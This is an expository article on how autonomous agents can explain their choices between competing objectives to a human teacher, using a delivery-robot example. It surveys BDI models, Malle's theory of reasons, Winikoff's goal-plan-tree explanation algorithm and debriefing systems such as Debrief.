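# How an agent can explain its behaviour to a human teacher, and why it chose one objective over another

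## The agent, the teacher and the choice to be explained

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to pursue objectives, such as a robot, a planning program or a language model with tools. It usually has a human teacher, who sets its tasks, corrects it and sometimes asks why it did what it did. Research on explainable agents studies how the agent can answer. The question is harder to answer when the agent sacrificed one objective for another, because the explanation must then account for both.

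A teacher needs to ask an agent why it acted as it did because the agent is autonomous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and act on its objectives without direct outside guidance. It contrasts this with classical factory automation, where engineers anticipate variations at the design stage and arrange the workspace to suit the machine. If a welding arm moves oddly, one can ask those engineers why. An autonomous robot meets combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody specified in advance, so the reason for its behaviour may exist only in its own computation.

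We will use a made-up example throughout. A robot has 60 units of battery. Delivering a parcel takes 35 units by either route, and mopping a spill takes 40, so it cannot do both. It values delivery at 0.8 and mopping at 0.6, and it delivers. The short route takes 6 minutes and disturbs 2 people; the long route takes 10 minutes and disturbs nobody. The robot takes the long route. Its teacher finds the floor still wet and the parcel four minutes later than it could have been, and asks why the robot delivered the parcel instead of mopping and why it took the long route.

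The teacher could not answer either question by watching the robot. Delivery was the more valued job, but it also used less battery, so a robot whose only objective was to save battery would have made the same choice. The long route fits a robot that avoids disturbing people, but also one whose out-of-date map shows the short corridor as closed. The teacher needs to know which explanation is correct, because that determines whether to correct a value or the map.

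### Goals, weights and policies

"The parcel is delivered" and "the floor is dry" are goals, which the robot either reaches or does not. The minutes taken and the number of people disturbed are quantities, which the robot tries to keep small. An objective can be either a goal or a quantity to keep small. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead from the present situation to a goal. Two plans that reach the same goal may still differ in the quantities, as the two routes do.

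To compare the routes, the robot needs weights, numbers that set how much each quantity counts relative to the other. Let $w_t$ be the weight on a minute and $w_d$ the weight on a person disturbed. The weighted total is $6w_t + 2w_d$ for the short route and $10w_t$ for the long one, and the robot takes the route with the lower total. It therefore goes the long way when $w_d$ is more than twice $w_t$, that is, when it counts disturbing one person as worse than taking two more minutes.

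Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, sees an advantage for explanation in each of two ways to encode an agent's objectives. Goals give a chain of actions an explicit end point, and numeric functions show how a plan handles trade-offs. Designers usually use one or the other, but Langley describes an earlier architecture that attaches functions to goals and uses their weighted sum to guide planning. The robot in the example also combines the two, since its goals have numbers attached.

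Some agents never write down a plan. They follow a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, and they may have learned it by trial and error from reward, a number that scores each action. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward function $R(s, a)$ measures the value of performing action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent's aim is to choose the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards from its initial state $s_0$:

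$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0,a_0) + R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the world might respond. If the robot's designers had trained it with a reward for the delivery, minus a penalty for every minute taken and every person disturbed, it could well have learned the same detour. But the weights on those terms would have shaped the policy during training, and the finished policy might contain little more than "at this junction, turn left". The answer to the teacher's question would then lie in the training reward rather than in the policy.

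Much of the early work on explaining AI systems dealt with single decisions, such as how a program classified an image. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, describes what those methods leave out when researchers apply them to agents that make a series of connected decisions. Finding the influential features of a situation may show what led a policy to choose an action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. The overview also separates three things a person may want explained: the decisions and what influenced them, the algorithm that produced them, and the environment as the agent models it. The robot's teacher asks about decisions, but if the map is out of date, the answer lies in the model of the environment, and an explanation that covers only weights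 and values would miss it.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Much research on agents that reason with symbols builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) gives the current definitions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, and may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it would like to bring about, and may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and must be consistent. The agent revises its beliefs when new sensor readings come in, generates desires based on those beliefs and its existing intentions, and then filters the desires down to intentions it considers achievable.

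In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) justified the psychological terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" on engineering grounds. They worked on an air-traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport. People might ask such a system to land flight QF001 at 19:00, land QF003 at 19:01 and maximise runway throughput, and it might not be able to do all of this at once. The system therefore needs to store the likely state of the world (a variable or a database is enough), its objectives with their priorities or payoffs, and the course of action it has currently chosen. These are its beliefs, desires and intentions, respectively. In the running example, the battery reading is a belief, both jobs are desires, and only the delivery becomes an intention.

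The teacher's two questions concern two kinds of reasoning that are separate throughout the agent's design. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey, distinguish deliberation, in which the agent decides what state of affairs to bring about, from means-ends reasoning, in which it decides how. The robot deliberates when it chooses the parcel over the spill, and uses means-ends reasoning when it chooses a route. Some of the languages in the survey have explicit mechanisms for deliberating when resources are scarce. In AgentSpeak(RT), a programmer can give each goal a priority and a deadline, and when the agent cannot meet every goal in time, it pursues a set with the highest priority among those it can meet. If a battery limit replaced the deadlines, the robot would choose the parcel under the same rule.

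Agiollo and Omicini note that agents in most BDI systems take ready-made plans from a library instead of computing them, so their means-ends reasoning is often limited. A robot built this way may have gone the long way because that was the only stored plan whose conditions held. In that case, it did not weigh minutes against people, so it has no such comparison to report.

Intentions complicate the matter further, because an agent that has committed to a plan does not keep reconsidering it. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a 1998 panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a simulated robot collected points on a grid while the points changed value, appeared and vanished. A robot that never replanned was more efficient than one that replanned at every change when the grid changed slowly, but it quickly became worse when the changes came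 fast. Georgeff concluded that an agent should commit to its plans and reconsider them only at crucial moments. If the spill appears when the robot is already halfway to its destination with the parcel, the robot may carry on without comparing the two jobs. Explaining its choice by citing 0.8 against 0.6 would then be false, even though both numbers are in its memory and are consistent with what it did.

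In the same discussion, Georgeff makes a point about recovering from failure that also bears on explanation. Conventional software runs each task without any record of why it is running it. A person who misses a train can still find another way because they remember where they were going. An agent with stored goals can recover in the same way, and the stored goal is also the first thing a teacher will ask about.

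### Patil's proposal

The pairing of teacher and agent comes from a short position paper, *Explainability in autonomous pedagogically structured scenarios* (Patil, 2022), which describes a group of agents organised like a classroom. A teacher assigns tasks to learners, who make plans and carry them out. Both sides may lack full knowledge of the environment's state or of each other's beliefs, so instructions and explanations have to pass in both directions repeatedly. Patil also wants learners to be able to reason about alternatives to what happened, so that they can use what they learn from mistakes on similar tasks.

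The paper calls for four kinds of explanation. Behavioural explanations explain the agent's behaviour to the teacher and other agents. Intention explanations give the agent's reasons for choosing a course of action, and may show how it prioritises planning tasks while it is operating. Timely explanations show a teacher who cannot monitor every agent constantly which instructions come first and which can wait. Perceptual explanations cover how and why the agent merged or discarded knowledge it gathered from other learners.

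In the example, the robot would give a behavioural explanation by saying why it delivered the parcel, and its reasons for taking the long route could count as an intention explanation. A message before departure, warning that the spill would have to wait, would be a timely explanation. If a second robot had reported a crowd in the short corridor, the reason for trusting that report would be part of a perceptual explanation. These kinds overlap, since intention and timely explanations both cover which task takes priority, and so does behavioural explanation, where Patil mentions the choice of one objective over another. The four kinds are better read as occasions when a teacher needs an explanation than as separate mechanisms.

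Patil makes three suggestions about behavioural explanation, each in a sentence or less. An agent could draw on its own experience of planning a similar task, or on other agents that have planned similar tasks. It could also give its teacher a contrastive explanation of why it achieved one objective over another, citing what made the difference between what it did and what it did not do.

Using another agent's history to explain an agent's behaviour is risky. Elsewhere in the paper, when discussing trustworthiness, Patil warns of malicious agents that share false plans or strategies, and an explanation built from such an agent's history would repeat whatever was false in it. Even a truthful history is of limited use, because it records why a different agent acted.

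The contrastive suggestion fits poorly with the paper's own account of BDI. Patil describes an agent's desires as the top-priority objective that it must achieve during a planning episode, meaning one run of planning and acting on a task. For Rao and Georgeff, an agent can have many desires at once, and these can be incompatible. A contrast between objectives needs this broader definition, because a robot that stored only its top objective could say that it was delivering a parcel but could say nothing about the spill.

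Patil identifies a need but offers no algorithm for any of this and reports no experiment. The paper closes with a call for a standard metric for explanations. Its teacher doesn't have to be human, and Patil argues that researchers have concentrated on explaining agents to people and neglected explanation between agents. This report assumes a human teacher, which lets it draw on the larger body of work. The agent must then explain itself in a form a person can understand, because a person cannot simply read its data structures.

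### What an agent needs in order to answer

Five years earlier, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, had set out in more detail what an agent must be able to do to explain itself to people. In one of their motivating cases, which is close to the problem of competing objectives, an autonomous military robot abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and its commander asks for a justification. Their agent receives instructions, carries them out with little or no interaction, and then summarises what it did and answers questions in a debriefing. They expect such a debriefing to be far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system does.

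An agent needs four abilities to explain its behaviour. It must be able to explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. It must be able to report the actions it carried out, in as much detail as the situation requires, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans. It must be able to explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted, and, if asked, say what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done had things gone differently. Finally, it must be able to explain all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever formalism it uses internally.

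To answer its teacher, the delivery robot mainly needs the ability to explain planning decisions. It should be able to say that it considered mopping, expected the two jobs together to need 75 units when it had 60, and valued the delivery more. The military robot must also explain to its commander why it dropped a goal it had already adopted. A list of its priorities does not explain the change and may make it look worse, because the abandoned goal ranked high. The commander needs to hear what happened between adopting the goal and abandoning it, such as the goal becoming unreachable or a more urgent one turning up. The robot can give this account of divergence and adaptation only if it noted the event at the time.

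For this reason, Langley and colleagues include memory among the three elements that such an agent must have. It needs a way to represent its choices and the criteria behind them, an episodic memory that records what it considered and why it chose as it did, and a way to find the relevant part of that memory when someone asks. They add that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so human judgements of its answers should be central to any evaluation.

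Langley and colleagues credit two earlier systems with parts of this: recording decisions during a mission, giving reasons on request and handling questions about what would have happened otherwise. Johnson (1994) built one for tactical air combat, and van Lent and others (2004) built the other for small military units. Both systems reacted to events using knowledge that people had supplied, and neither generated its own plans. Langley later noted a limitation that matters more for the teacher's question: they linked actions to objectives but did not state why some activities were preferable to others. Such a system could have told the teacher that the robot took the corridor to deliver the parcel, but not why that was preferable to the alternatives.

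In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no work that met all four of their requirements. Researchers are still studying the choice between objectives. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a doctoral project presented in 2026, Montese aims to explain when, how and why agents pursue and prioritise several intentions. Montese observes that existing approaches often assume an agent has a single goal or goals that are independent of one another. That assumption does not hold for the robot, because its two jobs draw on the same 60 units of battery.

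## What counts as a behavioural explanation

A behavioural explanation answers "why did you do that?" by citing what led the agent to act. Without further conditions, a page of sensor readings would qualify, and so might a reason the robot invented afterwards. An answer counts as a behavioural explanation if:

- it concerns something the agent did;
- it cites reasons the agent had when it acted;
- those reasons produced the act; and
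- the teacher can understand it.

The condition about reasons comes from psychologists who study how people explain behaviour, and the condition about what produced the act comes from philosophers of action. Langley and colleagues include explaining in understandable terms among the four abilities they require of an agent.

### Testing the conditions

The requirement that the agent did the thing matters because teachers sometimes ask about things it didn't do. If the teacher asks why the robot took the lift when it actually took the ramp, the right answer is that it didn't take the lift. If a porter carried the robot down the long corridor, the robot didn't act, so it has no reason to report.

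*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) defines reasons as the contents of mental states, mainly beliefs and desires, on which an agent based its intention to act. The agent must have been aware of them. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" stops making sense if Anne did not know that he had helped. Similarly, if cleaners had just waxed the short corridor and the robot would have slipped there, that would be a good reason to go the long way, but it was not the robot's reason if the robot did not know about the wax. A false belief can still be a reason. If the map wrongly showed the short corridor as closed, the robot explains its detour correctly by saying that it believed the corridor was closed.

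A robot may not be aware of anything in the human sense, so the condition needs a substitute for awareness. A workable substitute is that the procedure that made the choice must have used the information. A number stored in memory that the planner never reads is therefore not one of the robot's reasons.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) offers a test of whether the reasons produced the act. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. To test the robot's delivery, the teacher could first lower the value of delivery from 0.8 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for mopping, and repeat the task. The value made a difference if the robot now mops, but not if it still delivers. The teacher could then restore the 0.8 and raise the battery use of delivery from 35 units to 45,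 above the 40 for mopping. A robot that acts on its values will still deliver, while one that only saves battery will switch to mopping.

Removing one reason at a time to see whether the behaviour changes can miss reasons that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose a robot makes a delivery if that is either the job it values more or the one that takes less effort. When both are true, removing either reason alone leaves its behaviour unchanged, so neither appears to matter, even though together they explain the delivery. The teacher has to remove both at once to detect this.

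Whether an answer is understandable depends on who is asking. The inequality $10w_t < 6w_t + 2w_d$ may explain the detour to the engineer who set the weights, but a caretaker may need the same reason in words, such as "I would rather take four more minutes than disturb two people".

### What a behavioural explanation is not

A log contains the material for an explanation, but the teacher would have to find the relevant part. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations from a time-stamped trace of what a BDI agent believed, which plans were available to it and what it executed. The method selects the goals, beliefs and preferences that contributed to one act, and gives the time at which each did so. It leaves out any condition that an earlier step had already guaranteed.

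A description of the policy, such as "at this junction, turn left", lets the teacher predict what the robot will do but doesn't explain why it turns left. List cites a related distinction from Retzlaff and others, in which interpretability concerns how a model works, usually from a developer's point of view, while explainability concerns why it made a particular decision, from a user's point of view.

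Another common kind of answer is a list of influential inputs. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score each input by how much it contributed to a model's output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such scores explain agents that act over many steps. On an ordinary classification task, the methods ranked the inputs consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two benchmarks for language-model agents, the scores showed which broad behaviours went with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given failed run. The researchers had more success when a language model checked the record of each run against a list of behavioural rules, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely to show inconsistent tracking of the task's state. This check is useful for diagnosis, but it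 relies on the checking model's judgement and does not give the agent's reasons for breaking a rule.

Justifying an act means arguing that it was right. A justification can include the fact that the floor was waxed, even if the robot didn't know that. An explanation can show that the act was a mistake, for example because the robot relied on an out-of-date map. People easily confuse the two because giving an agent's reasons makes its act look sensible from its own point of view.

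A plausible story made up afterwards is the hardest to detect, because it can meet every condition for an explanation except identifying what produced the act. If the robot had already committed to its delivery when the spill appeared, "delivery mattered more to me" is such a story. Language-model agents can also make up such stories, so Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking each stated intention against the action that followed.

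### How people explain deliberate acts

The idea that explanations should cite reasons comes from research on how people explain one another's behaviour. According to *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005), people distinguish sharply between intentional and unintentional behaviour. They consider an action intentional if the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the necessary skill and was aware of fulfilling the intention while acting. They explain unintentional behaviour by its causes.

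People usually explain intentional behaviour by giving the agent's reasons, but they can also explain where those reasons came from, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. "Anne invited Ben because she is friendly" is an example, since Anne did not think "I am friendly, so I should invite Ben". People can also cite an enabling factor, something that made the action possible, as in "she hit her free throws because she had practised all week". The robot could likewise cite its wish to deliver the parcel (a reason), its training in a hospital where its designers taught it to value quiet (causal history) or last night's full charge (an enabling factor).

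Only the wish to deliver meets the definition above, though a teacher who wants to change the robot's values may need the causal history too. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses "behavioural explanation" more broadly and calls for tests that vary an agent's role, goals, memory and interaction partners. Some of those factors would be causal history in Malle's terms.

Reasons can be desires, beliefs or valuings. In one of Malle's examples, a student majors in psychology because she wants to go to graduate school in counselling (a desire) and thinks psychology is the right preparation (a belief). A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to the action or its outcome, such as liking snow. All three describe the agent's own point of view, so "she thought she was late" explains why someone rushed off even if she was early. Reasons must also make the action reasonable from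 that point of view. Because listeners expect this, a speaker can often give one reason and let them infer the rest.

Experiments strongly support the distinction between causes and reasons. Across 20 behaviours, the more intentional people judged a behaviour to be, the more they explained it with reasons rather than causes, with a correlation of at least 0.90. Reasons made up about 80% of explanations of intentional behaviour. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that summarises Malle's model for AI researchers, adds that people prefer to cite desires and omit beliefs that are already clear to the listener. But Malle and colleagues found that beliefs give more detail about how an agent decided, including the options it rejected. An agent that explains a choice to its teacher may therefore need to mention beliefs more often than people do.

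Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, divide explanations differently. They propose seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, and argue that people suspect different causes for different types of behaviour. Both accounts include goals, so the disagreement matters less when explaining an agent that plans than when explaining a person who acts out of anger.

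People also apply these concepts to machines. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the explanations people expected from robots included what the robot knew, wanted and perceived. This suggests that people will find such explanations familiar, but it isn't evidence that the explanations will be true. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) notes that adults sometimes accept purpose-based explanations even for inanimate processes, for example under time pressure.

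### Reading reasons from a goal-plan tree

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) turns Malle's three types of reason into an algorithm for BDI agents. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) restates the algorithm and extends it to questions of the form "why X instead of F?".

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent can achieve its goals. The nodes at the bottom are actions, each with preconditions that must hold beforehand and postconditions that hold afterwards. Every other node is a goal with children. For some goals, the agent must complete all the children, either in sequence or in any order. For others, it chooses one child, and each option may have a condition for when it is available.

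In the coffee scenario, Jo is an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. The tree offers three options:

- **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available. Jo gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee, which is free but bad. To get a card, Jo uses his own if he has one or borrows a colleague's if a colleague is available.
- **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office. Jo goes to the office, takes a pod and makes decent free coffee.
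- **Shop coffee**, if he has money. Jo goes to the shop, pays and gets good but expensive coffee.

To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm takes the tree and the trace, which is the sequence of actions the agent carried out. If X is not in the trace, it answers "I didn't". Otherwise it collects desires, beliefs and valuings.

1. **Desires.** It takes the goals above X in the tree, but drops any goal for which the agent had to choose one option. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee" and is more informative.
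2. **Beliefs that made X possible.** It takes the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except those that an earlier action necessarily brought about. An agent that bought shop coffee does not cite being at the shop, because going there made that true. It also takes the conditions attached to X and to the goals above it.
3. **Beliefs that ruled out alternatives.** At each choice on the way to X, it takes the conditions of other options that did not hold. If the agent considers its options in a fixed order, only those before the chosen one count. If the options are mutually exclusive, the algorithm adds nothing, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others failed.
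4. **Valuings.** If another option was available and the agent did not take it, the algorithm records that the agent preferred the chosen option. It does this only where the agent could choose freely, so not for options that are ordered or mutually exclusive.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. For "why did you get your own card?", Winikoff's algorithm returns six factors:

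| Factor | Type | Source in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | The goal above "get a staff card" |
| I had my own card | Belief | The precondition of getting it |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | The failed condition for office coffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | The available card the agent did not use |
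| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | The available coffee the agent did not buy |

The last factor would be surprising for Jo, who cares about quality more than money or distance and had money in his pocket, so he should have gone to the shop. The 2026 version of the algorithm infers the preference from the choice alone. The earlier version also labels each option with its quality, cost and distance, and can use these labels to explain why one was better. For example, it might explain that the agent chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer. The algorithm's valuings compare two options, whereas Malle's can be attitudes to a single thing, such as liking snow.

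The earlier version adds two kinds of factor. The agent can say that it did one thing to prepare for another, as in "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee". It can also report a failed attempt. If Ann leaves for a meeting before Jo reaches her office, Jo can explain his trip to the shop by saying that he tried to get office coffee and failed.

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of what the coffee agent did. People preferred either an explanation that combined valuings with beliefs or one that stated a concrete valuing over explanations based only on beliefs or on beliefs and goals. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people favoured explanations with valuings, beliefs and desires. Valuings were most strongly associated with preference, and statements about preparing for later actions did not increase it. These surveys measured which explanations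 people prefer, and those may not be the ones that best help them understand the agent.

The algorithm also distinguishes between the two possible reasons for the delivery robot's detour. Suppose a goal in the robot's tree has two options, the short route and the long one, and the short route requires the corridor to be open. The algorithm returns the belief that the corridor was closed if the map showed it as closed, and a preference for the long route if the map showed it as open.

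### Hard cases

Suppose the robot bumps into a chair, and a safety circuit cuts its motors before the planner can react. This is a reflex, and the correct answer to "why did you stop?" is that the bumper triggered the circuit. The robot would be wrong to say that it stopped to protect the chair, even if that is why an engineer installed the circuit. Malle and colleagues illustrate the distinction between reasons and causes with two sentences: "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well". The same desire is a reason for studying but only a cause of the nervousness. Since the robot had no reason for stopping, its answer is a causal explanation, which it should still give even though it falls outside the definition.

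A random choice between equally good options is harder to explain. If disturbing one person counts as much as taking two more minutes, the weighted totals for the two routes are equal, and the robot might choose at random. Delivering the parcel gives it a reason to take one of the routes, but not the long one in particular. If it takes the long route, the algorithm will still record a preference for it, because the short one was available. That record would be false, and a teacher who believed it might adjust a weight that did not decide the choice. To avoid this, the robot needs to store how it compared the options, so that it can report a tie.

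A learned policy may contain no goal. In Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, the agent learns a number for each action in each situation that estimates the total future reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) shows that these numbers alone do not reveal which outcome the agent expected, because different futures can be worth the same amount. The proposed method gives each action a map of the states the agent expects to reach after taking it. In a simulated taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed that the agent had found two different, equally good ways to proceed. For policies that use deep neural networks, the method loses its mathematical guarantee and gives only an approximation. Even an accurate map does not identify the agent's goal, since a robot may expect to pass through a lobby only on its way somewhere else.

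Montese describes another approach, which starts from a guess about what the agent wants. An observer specifies a desire as an action in a certain kind of situation, such as handing over the parcel at the recipient's desk. The method then uses the agent's past behaviour to estimate the probability that it will fulfil the desire from its current state, and treats this probability as the strength of its intention. A high probability can mean that the agent is strongly drawn to the outcome or merely that the outcome is easy to reach, and Montese is developing a measure to separate the two. The method also finds only desires that the observer thought to include. List's test helps here. The observer moves the recipient's desk, and if the robot still goes to the old location, it was not going there to reach the recipient.

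Finally, an agent may have a true reason that the teacher cannot follow. Suppose the robot chose its route by adding up 300 small terms, and no short list of them accounts for the result. A full report would be faithful but would explain nothing to the teacher. The robot could give part of the truth by naming the largest terms and saying that others mattered too. If it offered a simpler reason that played no part in the choice, its answer would be a plausible story. Even a partial answer can mislead, because listeners fill in missing reasons. If the robot says only "I wanted to deliver the parcel", the teacher may assume that it considered the spill.

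Long explanations can have drawbacks even when each part is simple. In two of the six scenarios that Winikoff tested, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex.

### Whether "belief" and "desire" are figures of speech

A sceptic may object that a robot has no reasons because it is only a mechanism running an algorithm, and that "the robot believed the corridor was closed" is just a convenient way of speaking. If the sceptic is right, no answer could meet the condition that the agent had the reasons it cites.

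In BDI agents, words such as "belief" name data structures, such as the store of current information that *Ex-Plan* calls the belief base. A programmer can find the entry that marks the corridor as closed, delete it and see whether the robot now takes the short route. The explanation is therefore a claim about the program that can be true or false, whether or not the robot has an inner life.

List gives two more general replies. A description of a system's algorithms and a description of its goals can both be correct, just as we can correctly describe a computer both in terms of currents in a chip and as running a word processor. And if we need to refer to a system's beliefs and goals to explain what it does, this is evidence that it has them, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence for gravity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further, holding that a system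 is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws on Dennett's view and others to defend ascribing beliefs and desires to language agents. Its example is a group of simulated characters that organised a Valentine's Day party, which would be hard to explain without mentioning the party as a goal.

The reply that appeals to data structures works only where the planner uses them. It does not cover a preference that the algorithm inferred from a choice, because the agent may not have stored any such preference.

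For a learned policy with no stored beliefs or goals, only the general replies remain. They may show that the policy has goals of some kind, but the teacher wants to know the reason for one act. A single act is usually consistent with several reasons, and the teacher can tell them apart only by looking at how the agent behaves in other situations.

Language models can give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which suggests that their words may not reflect stable beliefs. In response, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate internal beliefs might help a model predict text, so the question is largely empirical. Some newer BDI agents use a language model to write their plans. Winikoff and colleagues warn in their work on AgentSpeaX that such plans lack a stable symbolic structure and may be harder to trace. Such a robot could still report its belief that the corridor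 was closed, but it might have no record of why the language model proposed the long route.

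## Explanations drawn from records of past planning

The delivery is over by the time the teacher asks about the wet floor. The battery has run down, the people in the short corridor have left, and someone may have corrected the map. The robot can still give its reasons if it stored them or enough information to work them out again. An episode record is what the robot stores about one planning episode.

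### What the record must hold

Langley and colleagues want an agent's episodic memory to record the options it considered, its reasons for choosing, what it then did, and any unexpected event that made it change the plan. The reasons should show whether the agent was comparing single steps or whole plans. The researchers liken this memory to the transcripts that psychologists collect when they ask people to think aloud while solving a problem.

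The delivery robot needs five items. To fill them in, suppose each minute has a weight of 1 and each person disturbed has a weight of 3. The short route takes 6 minutes and disturbs two people, so its weighted total is 6 + (2 × 3) = 12, compared with 10 for the long route.

| Item | What the robot stores | What it could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs at the time | Battery at 60 units; parcel waiting; spill on the floor; short corridor open, with 2 people in it | "Did you know about the spill?" "Did you think the corridor was closed?" |
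| Options considered | Deliver, mop or do both; short route or long route | "Did you consider mopping at all?" |
| Expected result of each | Deliver: 35 units. Mop: 40 units. Both: 75 units. Short route: 6 minutes, 2 people disturbed. Long route: 10 minutes, nobody disturbed | "Why didn't you do both?" "What did you expect on the short route?" |
| Choice and deciding comparison | Deliver, because 0.8 is more than 0.6; long route, because 10 is less than 12 | "Why deliver instead of mopping?" "Was it a close call?" |
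| Outcome | Parcel delivered in 10 minutes; nobody disturbed; 25 units left; floor still wet | "Did it go as you expected?" |

To explain a choice later, the robot has to store the beliefs it held when it made that choice. Suppose it took a detour in the morning because its map wrongly showed the short corridor as closed, and an engineer corrected the map at noon. If the robot kept only the current map, it would report in the afternoon that the corridor was open and could not explain the detour.

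The options a robot considered matter because a robot that never considered mopping acts exactly like one that considered it and rejected it. The teacher would have to get the first robot to take spills into account, and might want to change a value in the second.

A planning record needs separate entries for expected results and actual outcomes. If a slow lift had stretched the trip to 13 minutes and the record held only the outcome, the robot would seem to have chosen a total of 13 over a total of 12, when it had actually chosen an expected total of 10.

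The comparison that decided the choice is the easiest item to lose, because a program usually doesn't need it afterwards. If the other items are kept, running the planner again may recover it.

### Debriefing after a mission

Debrief, one of the first systems to explain an agent's behaviour in a military simulation, worked by rerunning decisions. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, built it for a simulated fighter pilot. Human pilots describe each engagement after a mission and justify their key decisions, and Debrief let the simulated pilot do the same. It worked in four steps:

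1. During the mission, whenever the agent made a decision of a kind that a programmer had marked as explainable, Debrief recorded the decision and whatever had changed in the agent's state since the previous one.
2. When a user asked about a decision, Debrief rebuilt the state and ran the agent's own decision procedure on it, disconnected from the flight simulator. This checked that the agent would make the same choice again.
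3. It removed features of the state one at a time and reran the procedure. If the choice changed, that feature had mattered. If the feature was a complex object, such as an enemy aircraft, Debrief tested its attributes in the same way.
4. It reported the features that mattered and an action the agent might have taken if the situation had been slightly different.

Debrief had to rerun the agent seven times with altered states to explain why it had started using its weapons. Two reruns showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about the aircraft mattered. One reason Debrief gave was that the agent had already selected its path for the interception. It also gave an alternative action, flying towards the aircraft to reduce the distance. The user could then ask about a belief mentioned in the answer, such as that the rules of engagement allowed the agent to attack. Johnson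 added these questions after US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried the system often wanted to ask them. The pilots found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, but Johnson gives no measurements of how well they understood it.

The same method would work on the delivery robot. Removing the two people from the short corridor changes the totals to 6 and 10, and the robot takes the short route, so the people were a reason for the detour. The robot still delivers the parcel if the spill is removed, so the spill was not a reason for delivering. It mops if the parcel is removed, so mopping was the alternative.

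Johnson describes two weaknesses in Debrief. First, it saves the state only after the agent has selected an action, and by then the action may have altered the state. Debrief then has to look for a combination of the saved and previous states in which the agent would make the same choice. Second, it can miss that a decision depended on something being absent. If the robot set off because nobody had reserved the lift, the state may contain no entry for Debrief to remove. A programmer can avoid this by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", for missing information.

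Rerunning a decision with one feature removed at a time can also mislead, because it misses two reasons that were each sufficient on their own. A rerun explains the original decision only if the decision procedure hasn't changed. If an engineer has since cut the weight on disturbing people from 3 to 1, the totals become 8 and 10, and the robot now takes the short route. The record should therefore include the weights and the version of the program.

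van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, built a system that kept a larger log but reran nothing. It was part of Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army officer commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The game logged every shot, every new or changed unit and every new or changed task, each with a time stamp. A mission of between 30 minutes and two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of entries. Afterwards, the officer could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon. These covered its mission, the status of that mission, how the platoon had divided itself up, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left.

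None of these is a "why?" question. The system could report that a platoon was clearing a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. It could not explain why the perimeter came first, because the programmers had recorded the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Langley and colleagues credit the system with answering "what if" questions, but van Lent and colleagues state that, unlike Debrief, it does not simulate alternatives.

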